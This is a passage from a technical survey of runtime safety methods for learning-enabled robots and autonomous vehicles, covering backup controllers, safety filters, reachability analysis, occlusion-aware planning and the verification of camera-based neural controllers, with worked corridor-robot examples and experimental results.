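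The implicit design handles a new obstacle better. Once the sensors detect the box, the next simulation can include it, whereas a stored region would need recomputing. But errors in the simulation grow with its length, and a simulation that checks the position only at certain moments can miss a brief collision between them.

A switch to full braking is abrupt. If the main controller takes over again as soon as the robot is back in the permitted region, control can switch rapidly between it and the backup. This *chattering* wears out motors and brakes and is unpleasant for passengers. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until a release condition is met, such as a clear path or a human operator's approval.

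Another is to adjust the action gradually. An *active set invariance filter* picks the permitted action closest to the one proposed, and the limits on what it permits tighten as danger approaches. For the corridor robot without a reaction delay, let s be the spare distance, meaning the gap to the obstacle minus the braking distance v²/4. If the robot's acceleration is a, then s changes at the rate −v − va/2. The filter could require that s never shrink faster than s metres per second:

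−v − va/2 ≥ −s

At 4 m/s this becomes a ≤ s/2 − 2. With 4 m to spare the robot may hold its speed, with 2 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and with nothing to spare it must brake fully. Full braking always satisfies the inequality as long as s isn't negative, so the filter always has an action it can permit. However, it starts to slow the robot earlier than a switch would, and it needs more computation.

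### A new escape plan at every step

Braking in a straight line is a simple backup, but some systems need a longer manoeuvre that depends on where they are. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, compute one afresh at each step:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. An optimiser looks for a plan of N steps that breaks no constraint and ends in a region already known to be safe. The plan's opening action must be as close as possible to the proposed one.
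3. If the optimiser finds a plan, the machine takes its opening action.
4. If it finds none, the machine continues with the most recent plan. When that plan runs out, the machine is in the known safe region, where a simple controller can keep it safe.

A *predictive safety filter* uses a linear model with a bounded disturbance. A feedback controller keeps the real machine within a fixed distance of the plan, and the plan stays at least that far from every limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that under these assumptions the machine never breaks a constraint, even if the optimiser finds no new plan for many steps in a row.

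A simulation of a weight on a spring tested the filter with a model whose parameters were 20 per cent wrong. Six hundred measurements of the true system provided an estimate of how far it might stray from the plan, with a probability of 0.97 that the estimate was adequate. The proposed actions alone would have broken the limits within the first few steps. The filter prevented this and changed the actions only near the edge of its safe region.

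The region can also grow during use. Any state from which the optimiser has found a plan is safe, and for this type of problem, every state between such states is safe too. After 115 steps in a second simulation, the known safe region covered a significant part of the state space.

Continuing with the old plan is safe only if the constraints haven't changed since the optimiser made it. A box that lands across the planned path breaks step 4, so the filter immediately needs a new plan, which may not exist. Calculating one can also take considerable time. *Shield-Loco* (2026) tested a predictive filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, where it moved the robot's planned footholds off objects on the floor. All the hardware runs succeeded. Looking eight steps ahead made the filter intervene less aggressively than looking six ahead, but each calculation took about 400 milliseconds instead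 of 200. At 4 m/s, the corridor robot would cover 1.6 m during the longer calculation.

### Becoming cautious when the model predicts badly

The methods described so far rely on a model to predict where the machine will go. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) added a continuous check on the model itself. They tested it on small drones learning to fly up and down between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 m above it.

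The model predicts the drone's vertical acceleration from gravity and the thrust of its motors. The disturbance d is the difference between the measured and predicted accelerations, and it may vary with height and speed. A statistical method called a *Gaussian process* uses flight data to estimate d and the uncertainty of that estimate at each height and speed. The disturbance bound is the range that contains d with 95 per cent probability.

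Next, a computer solves a game in which the controller steers the drone away from the floor and ceiling while a bounded disturbance pushes it toward them. The solution is a function V, whose value at each state is the smallest margin the drone will ever have from then on if both sides act optimally. Unlike a barrier certificate, V is positive on safe states. The learned controller may do anything while V is positive, and a safe controller takes over when V reaches zero.

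This is a Simplex system with a measured disturbance bound, except that the safe controller also takes over when the bound looks doubtful, even if V is still well above zero. Suppose the original data give an estimate of zero for d with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², so the 95 per cent bound runs from −1.96 to 1.96 m/s². New measurements then move the estimate to 1.5 m/s², with the same standard deviation. The probability that d lies within the bound falls to about 68 per cent, so the safe controller intervenes if the designer has set a threshold of 80 per cent.

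A safety guarantee can still hold when its disturbance bound is wrong in some states, if the safe controller intervenes early enough. Fisac and colleagues prove that the controller can keep V from falling below a given value if the bound is correct at every state where V has that value. The bound can be wrong closer to the floor, as long as the drone turns back before it gets there.

They ran three experiments:

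- **An untrained controller.** The drone began in mid-air with a learned controller whose weights were all zero, so it fell. The safe controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 60 seconds, the drone could roughly follow its target path, and it never crashed.
- **A bound based on too little data.** After 10 seconds of flight, the computer replaced its cautious initial bound with a narrower one, which turned out to be too narrow. The check detected this and kept the drone away from the floor until 20 seconds of data gave a better bound.
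- **A fan.** The initial bound allowed disturbances of up to 2 m/s² in either direction. After about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a fan that blew at the drone from near the floor. With the check, the drone stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. Without it, the drone hit the ground repeatedly.

The fan experiment is direct evidence that a monitor can protect a machine from unmodelled uncertainty, since the software had no information about the fans. But the conditions were favourable. The airflow got stronger towards the floor, so the drone could measure a small discrepancy before it met a dangerous one, and a motion-capture system supplied its exact position. The experiments also used a weaker version of the check, which considers only the drone's current state and doesn't guarantee safety over the whole flight. The stronger version requires a joint probability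 over many states, and the available methods could handle only about 25 states at a time.

A box would not have triggered this check, because it has no effect on the drone's acceleration until the drone hits it.

### Checking a certificate only where the system is going

Fisac and colleagues could compute V for the whole state space because their model had only two state variables. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) avoids that computation for larger systems by checking a neural certificate during operation, and only in the region the system could soon reach.

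If a check needs 100 grid points along each of six dimensions, the full grid has 100⁶, or 10¹², points. A single path through the same space needs only about 100. The real saving is smaller, because nobody knows the exact path in advance and the monitor has to check every state the system might reach. Over a few seconds, those states are still a tiny part of the full space.

The monitor uses the system model and the limits on the controller's actions, such as maximum thrust, to compute a region that contains every state the system could reach up to some time ahead. It doesn't need a description of how the controller works. If the region doesn't touch the unsafe set, no further check is necessary. If it does, the monitor finds the part of the certificate's boundary (where B is zero) that lies between the system and the unsafe set. The certificate is a ReLU network, which is linear within each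 of many small pieces of the state space, so the monitor can check the certificate conditions on each piece with linear inequalities. If any piece fails, the monitor raises an alarm and a backup controller can take over.

The monitor must raise the alarm early enough for the backup controller to act. If observations are ε seconds apart and the backup needs h seconds, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε seconds. A check that starts at time t may finish as late as t + ε, and the system relies on its result until the next check finishes, which may be as late as t + 2ε. The backup still needs h seconds after that. The corridor robot needs 0.5 s to react and 2 s to brake, so with ten observations a second, each check must cover the next 2.7 s and finish within 0.1 s.

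Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with three variables for position and three for velocity. The controller acted every 0.1 s. For each certificate network, they compared the monitor with a complete check before operation, using 323 runs from random starting states.

| Layers × neurons per layer | Complete check beforehand | Runs with an alarm, looking 4 s ahead | Runs with an alarm, looking 20 s ahead |
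|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | Verified in 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 8 | Verified in 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | No result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | Found faulty in 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor thus found faults in a certificate that the complete check could neither verify nor reject. (The published counts for that network at 20 s add up to only 306 runs.) Looking 4 s ahead revealed few faults, because the region was small and often missed the faulty parts of the certificate. An alarm means the proof fails somewhere nearby, but the satellite might still have been safe.

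The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 milliseconds available. But every check must meet the timing condition, and the average doesn't rule out occasional slow checks. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks can take longer near the certificate's boundary, where a late alarm would matter most. Their monitor can detect a faulty certificate, but it may miss errors in the model of the satellite's motion because it relies on the same kind of model as a check done before operation.

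*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses the observed motion instead, for systems with random disturbances. A monitor that repeatedly tests the same certificate will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. The paper's monitor accumulates evidence so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole run stays below a chosen level, however long the run lasts. This does not guarantee how quickly the monitor will detect a real fault.

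### Hazards that nobody gave the monitor

A monitor checks only for hazards that its designers anticipated. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) makes this objection to most current safety filters, which assume that the relevant hazards are already known. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) is one of the papers that state this limit openly. It describes a filter that predicts how objects will move, and it claims safety only for a fixed list of objects.

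*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because no evidence gathered at design time can guarantee that a system will meet only behaviour its designers anticipated. But in the paper's scheme, the monitor's safety conditions come from design-time verification and its alarm thresholds come from tests. The monitor could therefore fail to cover a hazard that the designers missed.

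The best approach is to monitor effects instead of listing causes. The drone's check would have responded to a damaged propeller as well as to a fan, because both change how it accelerates. For obstacles, this means using whatever the sensors report instead of a list. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) trained filters that compute a safety value directly from sensor readings, 200 times a second. With obstacle sizes absent from training, the filters' success rates fell by at most two percentage points, while the success rate of a filter based on a geometric formula fell to 45 per cent. This is good evidence, though not a proof, that learned filters can handle unfamiliar obstacles of a familiar kind. The method assumes that obstacles stand still. In one hardware run, the safety value briefly went negative, and only the extra margin around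 the robot prevented a collision. Filters of this type also cannot respond to obstacles that the sensors miss.

### When stopping is dangerous

The corridor robot is safe once it stands still, but *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* gives examples of robots that aren't: sudden braking can spill a hot drink, dropping an object can hurt someone, and a robot that freezes in mid-movement can fall over. In terms of the Simplex proof, the designers have left these harms out of the unsafe set. If the unsafe set includes spilling hot tea on someone, full braking may no longer be a valid backup, and the switch to gentler braking has to come earlier.

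A system with several backups needs a way to choose between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If a separate backup handles each danger, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary while doing so. A single backup that accounts for both dangers could find a better manoeuvre, but it takes much longer and costs more to develop.

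*FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter that tries to minimise the worst harm it predicts when it finds no safe action. A humanoid robot with 29 joints ran the software in demonstrations. However, the filter has no formal guarantee, and the paper gives no safety statistics for the real robot.

### The cost of frequent interventions

A robot may be safe but unable to do useful work if its backup controller keeps taking over. Interventions can also slow learning. In the first drone experiment, the safe controller interrupted so often that the learned controller initially got little information about the effects of its own actions.

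Designers can reduce interventions by enlarging the region in which the main controller can act freely. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a mobile robot several verified backup controllers. During operation, the system works out which states these controllers can recover from in the current situation. It stayed safe when the experimenters introduced faults, and it protected a main controller trained to imitate examples. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) combines a safety proof with a probabilistic guarantee about how restrictive the filter is.

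The main controller can also learn to need fewer interventions. *FAITH* trains it with the filter already in place and rewards it only for doing its task, so training never has to trade safety against reward. *Synergistic Simplex* describes a variant of Simplex called Neural Simplex, in which the backup passes some information to the main controller to prevent unnecessary switches.

How much interruption is acceptable depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues say lift doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, since people can take the stairs. A false alarm in an aircraft is more serious, because it can interrupt the flight and lead the pilot to switch the protection off. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against adding a monitor and backup if a simple controller can do the job, because each extra component can also fail.

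## Treating everything unseen as an obstacle

A robot can account for an unknown box by treating every place as an obstacle until its sensors show that the place is empty. The unsafe set then contains the box from the start. When the robot gets close enough to see the spot, it keeps the spot in the unsafe set if the box is there and removes it if the spot is empty. As long as nothing moves, new information can only shrink the unsafe set, so it can't invalidate a proof that already holds. In local repair, by contrast, every new obstacle enlarged the unsafe set and could break the old certificate.

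The price is speed, because the robot must always be able to stop within the space it can see.

### How visibility limits speed

Suppose the corridor robot can see 3 m of free floor ahead. Its brakes take hold half a second after the decision to stop and then slow it by 2 m/s every second. At speed v it covers 0.5v during the delay and v²/4 while braking, and both distances have to fit into the visible space:

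0.5v + v²/4 ≤ 3

Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 to both sides gives (v + 1)² ≤ 13, so v can be at most √13 − 1, or about 2.6 m/s. To drive at 4 m/s, as it did before, the robot needs 6 m of visible floor. With 12 m it could drive at 6 m/s. Seeing four times as far lets it drive only 2.3 times as fast, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

This rule protects the robot from a box anywhere in the corridor, provided the box was there before the robot saw the spot.

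### A game against the worst case

A single formula describes the safe set of a robot that can only brake. A robot that can also steer has many more ways to avoid a collision, and no simple formula describes its safe set in a cluttered room. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the set numerically by solving the game that Fisac and colleagues used for their drones, in which a controller maximizes the safety margin and a disturbance minimizes it.

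Here the margin l(x) is the distance from state x to the nearest obstacle, with a negative sign inside obstacles. As before, V(x) is the smallest margin from x onwards when the controller chooses actions u to maximize it and the disturbance d acts to minimize it. The safe set contains the states where V is positive. The remaining states form the *backward reachable set*, from which the disturbance can force a collision whatever the controller does.

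A computer finds V on a grid of states. It begins with V(x) = l(x) and then repeats the update

V_new(x) = min( l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) )

where x′ is the state a short time later. After one round, V is the worst margin over one time step, and after k rounds it is the worst margin over k steps. When the values stop changing, V covers the whole future. In continuous time, the update becomes a differential equation of a type named after William Hamilton and Carl Jacobi. The disturbance chooses after the controller in each step, which gives it an advantage and keeps the result cautious.

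Suppose the corridor robot's brakes respond at once but can slow it by anywhere from 1.6 to 2 m/s². The controller's best action is full braking, and the worst disturbance limits that braking to 1.6 m/s². At speed v with g metres of free floor ahead, V is g − v²/3.2. At 4 m/s with 6 m of free floor, V is 1, so the robot would stop with at least a metre to spare. With 4.5 m, V is −0.5 and the robot may crash.

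The solution gives the best action in every state, so it provides a backup controller as well as a safe set. Like other grid-based methods, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is practical only for systems with a few state variables.

### Updating the safe set while the robot explores

Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, apply this game to a robot that has no map:

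1. The robot starts in a small region known to be clear. The computer solves the game with everything outside the region as an obstacle, which gives the first safe set.
2. Inside the safe set, a *planner* (the software that chooses the route) may do anything. At the edge of the set, the backup controller takes over and steers the robot back inside.
3. As the robot moves, it adds any space that its sensors show to be free to its map.
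4. At regular intervals, the computer solves the game again for the larger map, and the robot switches to the new safe set.

The old safe set remains valid until the new one is ready, because the space it relies on is still free. A slow computer delays the robot at the edge of the old set but doesn't put it in danger. The simulated car in the main example can't stop, since its minimum speed is 0.1 m/s, so its safe set contains only states from which it can keep moving within known free space forever.

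Solving the whole game each time would still be far too slow, so Bajcsy and colleagues use two shortcuts. One, the *warm start*, begins the calculation with the old V instead of l, except at states that the sensors have just shown to be free. Most of the old values are already nearly right and need only small corrections.

The warm start may make some safe states look unsafe, but it can't make an unsafe state look safe. The old V was never above the old l, because the worst margin over the whole future can't be larger than the margin now. The old l was never above the new l, because the obstacles have only shrunk. The warm start therefore begins at or below the starting values of a full calculation. Each round takes only minimums and maximums, so lower inputs can't produce higher outputs, and the final V is never above the true one. Bansal (2020), in *Safe and Data-Efficient Learning for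 Robotics*, gives a somewhat artificial example in which a warm start gets stuck at values that are too low, but says that in practice it generally reaches the exact solution.

The *local update* also recomputes V only at states on a list, which starts with the newly freed states and their neighbours on the grid. States leave the list when their values stop changing, and the neighbours of the others join it. The calculation ends when the list is empty. The updated region therefore grows as far as the change affects V, whereas someone has to choose the size of Lv and colleagues' repair region beforehand.

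The simulations used a lidar (a laser scanner) that covered 3 m in every direction and a camera that saw up to 20 m but only within a 60-degree angle. The table gives the average time in seconds for one update and the share of states the local update wrongly counted as unsafe.

| Sensor and planner | Full solution | Warm start | Local update | States lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, random sampling | 45.7 | 26.3 | 0.6 | 0.5% |
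| Camera, smooth curves | 51.7 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| Lidar, random sampling | 21.1 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| Lidar, smooth curves | 25.3 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2% |

These times come from MATLAB on a desktop computer, and better software could probably reduce them a lot. Bansal reports that a simulation of 50 drones, based on a three-variable problem of this type, took 2.8 hours in MATLAB and less than two minutes on two graphics processors.

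The car reached its goal in every combination without a collision. The backup controller intervened more often with the camera, because the camera's narrow view left more of the surroundings unexplored.

Bajcsy and colleagues also tested a learned planner that works from camera images. In a simulated building, the planner on its own drove the robot into a door. With the safety framework, the backup controller turned the robot on the spot near the doorway, which brought more of the room into view, and the robot then got through. In a physical test, a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, cut a corner and hit a chair when the planner ran alone. With the framework, it avoided the chair and reached its goal.

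To avoid the delays and errors of live mapping, the experimenters mapped the room before the TurtleBot trial and gave the robot only the part of the map within its camera's current view. The trial therefore shows that the safe set and the backup controller work on a real machine, but not that the robot can tell free floor from an obstacle. The proof assumes perfect sensing within range and exact knowledge of the robot's own state.

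The method also assumes that nothing in the surroundings moves. Its map includes all space that has ever looked free, and nothing is ever removed. If somebody puts a box down in a spot the robot has already seen to be free, the published method will continue to count that spot as free, even with the box in full view. It handles the box in the corridor only if the box was there before the robot first saw that spot.

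### One shield for each possible obstacle

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, do much of the calculation before the robot sets out. The robot sees a small square of floor around itself, which the software divides into cells. The coarsest grid has 400 cells, any combination of which may be blocked, so preparing a shield for each combination would take 2⁴⁰⁰ calculations.

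They instead compute one shield per cell, assuming that only that cell is blocked. Each shield lists, for every state, all the actions that are safe forever. When the robot sees which cells are blocked, it intersects their shields, keeping only the actions they all allow.

Intersection alone isn't enough, because it leaves no action in some states, such as those in front of the crate and the pallet. The software removes these dead ends from the set of permitted states, along with every action that could lead to them. This may create new dead ends, so the software repeats the step until none are left.

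The resulting shield is as permissive as one computed from scratch on the same grid. A controller that avoids all the obstacles also avoids each one separately, so every action it takes is on every individual shield's list and remains when the lists are intersected. The calculation is faster than starting from scratch because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions.

Every shield also treats a fence around the visible square as blocked, because the robot can't see beyond it. The square moves with the robot, so each step needs a new shield, and the new shield may reject the state the robot is already in. For example, the robot may have needed the whole of the old square to turn round, and an obstacle has just come into view at the edge of the new one. The robot therefore keeps using the old shield until it reaches a state that the newest shield accepts. The old shield is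 still valid because it keeps the robot inside the old square, where all the obstacles are known and stationary.

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on 70 simulated navigation tasks at each of three grid sizes. Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. Adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. This was up to five times as fast as computing a new shield. No run was unsafe, as expected from the proof, but the robot sometimes got stuck.

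The simulated robot acts every 0.1 s, so an adaptation that takes a few seconds cannot finish between two actions. Based on the handover rule, a real robot could keep the old shield while it computes the new one. It would have to stay inside the old square until then, so it would often have to slow down or wait.

In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ain, Kole and colleagues check a drone's fixed mission plan entirely before operation. A solver searches for any arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones, within stated limits, that would make the mission fail. If it finds none, the plan works for every such arrangement, and the drone needn't slow down for unseen space. But the result doesn't cover surroundings outside the limits, such as those with one more obstacle than the engineers allowed for.

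### Road users who may be hidden

On a road, space that was free a moment ago may now be occupied, and a vehicle may come out of space the car can't see. In February 2024, a Waymo driverless car in San Francisco hit a cyclist whom a delivery truck had hidden from view. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes this collision and two others like it.

If carts may emerge from the unseen part of the corridor at up to 1.5 m/s, the robot has to slow down further. For passive safety, it must have stopped before a cart can reach it. The robot takes 0.5 + v/2 seconds to stop, and a cart covers 1.5 times that many metres in the meantime. The condition becomes

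0.5v + v²/4 + 1.5(0.5 + v/2) ≤ 3

The limit falls from 2.6 m/s to about 1.4 m/s.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) is an early example of this approach on roads. It represents unseen space as possible road users with any position and speed within given ranges, and predicts everywhere they could go. A planner that avoided all those places had no collisions in three test scenarios at intersections.

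That is more cautious than necessary, because a car often has information about places that are currently hidden from its sensors. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) uses the car's earlier sensor readings. At each time step, the software expands the set of places where a hidden road user could be by as far as that road user could have moved, then removes the places the sensors now show to be free. Suppose the corridor robot detected two seconds ago that the first 10 m of a side corridor were empty, but a shelf now blocks the view. A cart can have come at most 3 m closer since then, so the nearest 7 m must still be empty.

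### Checking each manoeuvre before driving it

Visible road users are also unpredictable. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for *legal safety*, which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. TUM, the university where they worked, reports in *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that the software looks three to six seconds ahead.

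Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the method in detail. In each planning cycle:

1. Any planner, learned or not, proposes a manoeuvre, usually based on what the other road users will most likely do.
2. The software computes every place that the others could legally reach.
3. It finds the last moment in the manoeuvre at which the car could still escape by braking or swerving.
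4. It plans an escape from that moment to a state in which the car can remain safe, such as a standstill in a suitable place.

If all this succeeds, the car may drive the manoeuvre. Otherwise it continues with the last manoeuvre that passed, including its escape. The car starts at a standstill, so by induction it always has a verified escape.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter uses the same induction, but its old plan can become invalid if an obstacle moves into the planned path. In the approach discussed here, the old plan already allows for every legal movement by other agents, so it remains valid as long as they follow the rules.

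Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one experiment, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds, steered from side to side and ignored a foam car in the BMW's lane. The safety software stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car. In other experiments, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated car that cut in, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian whose movement was simulated. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these three scenarios.

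To find out how often the software would intervene in ordinary traffic, the researchers recorded four drives by a human on a 17 km route near Munich and checked the driver's actions afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the software would have taken over in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64 per cent. Of these interventions, 47 were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front. Most of the other 54 happened because the software didn't include right-of-way rules, and some because the solver failed to find an escape. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 per cent.

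These figures suggest that a car using a worst-case check could still make progress in city traffic. However, the driver had the right of way on most of the route, and the software never controlled the car during these drives.

The rate is low partly because the prediction assumes that other road users obey the traffic rules. If they could do anything physically possible, an oncoming car could swerve across the centre line at any moment, and there would often be no escape. The prediction can adapt to a road user who breaks a rule, but the guarantee doesn't cover a collision that this road user causes. The guarantee also depends on the values assumed in the prediction. In the BMW experiments, the assumed top speed for pedestrians was 2 m/s, so a running child would have been outside the model.

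In later planners, the escape is part of the design. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every component that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply an escape, and a separate check tests the escape against the worst-case movements of other road users. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) plans two routes from the same starting state, one to make progress past a hidden area and one to fall back on.

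### Braking late or slowing early

A safety filter around a planner that ignores hidden road users can be safe but very unpleasant. Nyberg and colleagues showed this with a simulated car approaching the crest of a hill. The car starts at 14 m/s and aims for 15 m/s, but its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m near the crest. With braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s, the formula for the corridor robot limits the car's speed to about 11.3 m/s when its view is 15 m.

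They compared three versions of the planner. Without any allowance for hidden vehicles, the car couldn't stop in time for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. With a safety filter added, it drove normally for two seconds and then made an emergency stop whether or not anything was there. If the road was clear, it accelerated hard until the filter intervened again. Their own planner plans the best route assuming nothing will appear, but accepts a step only if the car could still avoid anything that might. With this planner, the car slowed gently before the crest, never needed the filter, and could still stop for the hidden vehicle.

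Much of the discomfort therefore comes from a planner that doesn't take the safety rule into account. Passengers may even like a well-designed safety layer. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes user studies suggesting that an adaptive cruise control system made passengers feel significantly safer and more comfortable.

### Robots that freeze, and moving to see more

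Better planning can't remove the speed limit, and sometimes the limit is zero. Suppose the corridor robot has to pass a side corridor and plans to keep 0.5 m from the corner. A cart just behind the corner, rolling at 1.5 m/s, could reach the robot in a third of a second, before the robot's brakes take hold. However slowly the robot moves, it can't guarantee that it will have stopped by then, so it freezes.

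If the robot swings out and passes 1.5 m from the corner, the cart needs one second to reach it. After the half-second delay, the robot has another half second to brake, which is enough to stop from 1 m/s. The robot can now get past, and the wider path also lets it see farther into the side corridor as it approaches. The planner in *OA-MPC* (2022) finds such paths by itself. It keeps a robot away from every place an unseen pedestrian could reach, so the robot takes wide turns around blind corners.

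*Active perception* means choosing movements for the information they provide. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) applies it to driving and describes earlier planners that predict what a car will be able to see from each future position. The robot that Feng and colleagues trained to follow a river with its lamp on learned something similar. Nyberg and colleagues mention that vehicles can also share what they see by radio. This requires other vehicles or roadside equipment with a better view.

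Moving to see more helps only if some safe movement reveals more space. If a corridor is too narrow for the robot to swing out, someone has to either accept a weaker guarantee or change the surroundings, for example by putting up a mirror or lowering the speed limit for carts. At 0.5 m/s, a cart would take one second to cover the half metre from the corner, and the robot could pass at 1 m/s without swinging out.

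All these methods assume that space is free if the sensors report it as free. Nyberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the field of view by a small margin, so that the car treats the edges of what it can see as hidden. This could compensate for small errors about where the free space ends, but not for a box in the middle of the view that the sensors miss.

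## Guarantees that depend on cameras and lidar

The safeguards described so far can't protect the corridor robot from a box that its camera software fails to detect. A proof that the robot avoids the box also has to cover the step from the box to the sensor reading, which usually involves a neural network.

### Why nobody can define an obstacle in pixels

The obvious requirement is that the network reports an obstacle whenever one is in view. To check this, a verifier needs a condition on pixel brightness that identifies which images contain an obstacle. Nobody has such a condition, because a box can be any colour, at any angle, in shadow or half hidden by a shelf. If one existed, it could replace the network as the detector. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) say in *Certified Control* that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because nobody can state briefly what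 the right output is for each input.

Checking every possible image doesn't help. A greyscale image of just 8 × 16 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, has 256¹²⁸ possible versions, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of them look like television static, and a network that fails on static may still be safe. The verifier needs the set of images a camera could plausibly take. For an aircraft on a runway, that means defining every image that looks like a runway, as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*.

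Network verifiers typically check how a network behaves under small changes to a real photograph. These checks cover noise, but not skid marks or a change in the light.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Much of the early work used TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The network takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A simple rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

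Katz and colleagues verified a small version of this system by replacing the camera with a second neural network that generates images. They trained this generator on 10,000 simulated pictures of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers that represent everything else that can vary, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which existing tools can analyse.

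The aircraft's possible positions and headings were divided into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause, and used these to work out which cells the aircraft could enter next. If its heading error is reasonably small, the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it and settles near the centre line within 16 seconds. The check was inconclusive when the aircraft was near the edge and pointing outwards.

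The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. They also found that extreme values of the generator's random inputs often produced flawed images, so they narrowed the permitted range from ±1 to ±0.8. Narrowing the range was sensible, but it means the designer partly chooses what the proof covers.

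*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that they had also shrunk the images, originally 200 × 360 pixels and in colour, to make the problem manageable. That paper introduced a harder test, in which a car has to brake for a stationary obstacle, and left about 38 per cent of the starting states undecided. The taxiing network is now a benchmark in the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues run.

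Later papers differ on whether to keep the random inputs. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes them because they have no physical meaning and force the verifier to consider images that no camera would take. Its generator produces one image per state, and the resulting bounds on how safely the system behaves were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with random inputs. But such a generator can't represent a change in the weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the random inputs and gives them a meaning, such as the lighting, so that a range of inputs corresponds to a range of real conditions.

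This seems the better compromise, since a guarantee for a stated range of lighting is something an engineer can use. Akinwande and colleagues also improved the verifier, and the braking test shows how much computation is involved:

| Version of the braking test | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, older verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 GPU-hours |
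| Greyscale, new verifier | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour, new generator and verifier | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

The images are only 32 × 32 pixels, and how many cells the verifier can prove safe depends heavily on the network. In ten GPU-hours, it proved 120 cells safe with a simple network for reading the distance, but only 10 with a larger network of a more modern type, whose distance errors were less than half as big.

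Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera. For example, a generator trained on images of an empty runway never produces an image with a fuel truck in it, so the proof doesn't cover the truck, and the method includes no check that would detect one. Hitting a truck also wouldn't count as a failure in the taxiing study, because the unsafe set contains only the area off the runway.

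### Replacing the camera and the network with error rates

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies the full TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. The paper replaces both the camera and the network with a table of how often the network was wrong on 11,108 images. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 of these. TaxiNet read 67.5 per cent of those correctly, 30.4 per cent as heading left and 2.1 per cent as heading right.

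With such a table, the whole system can be modeled as a random process with known probabilities. A program can then compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. This computation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, and the size of the network doesn't affect it.

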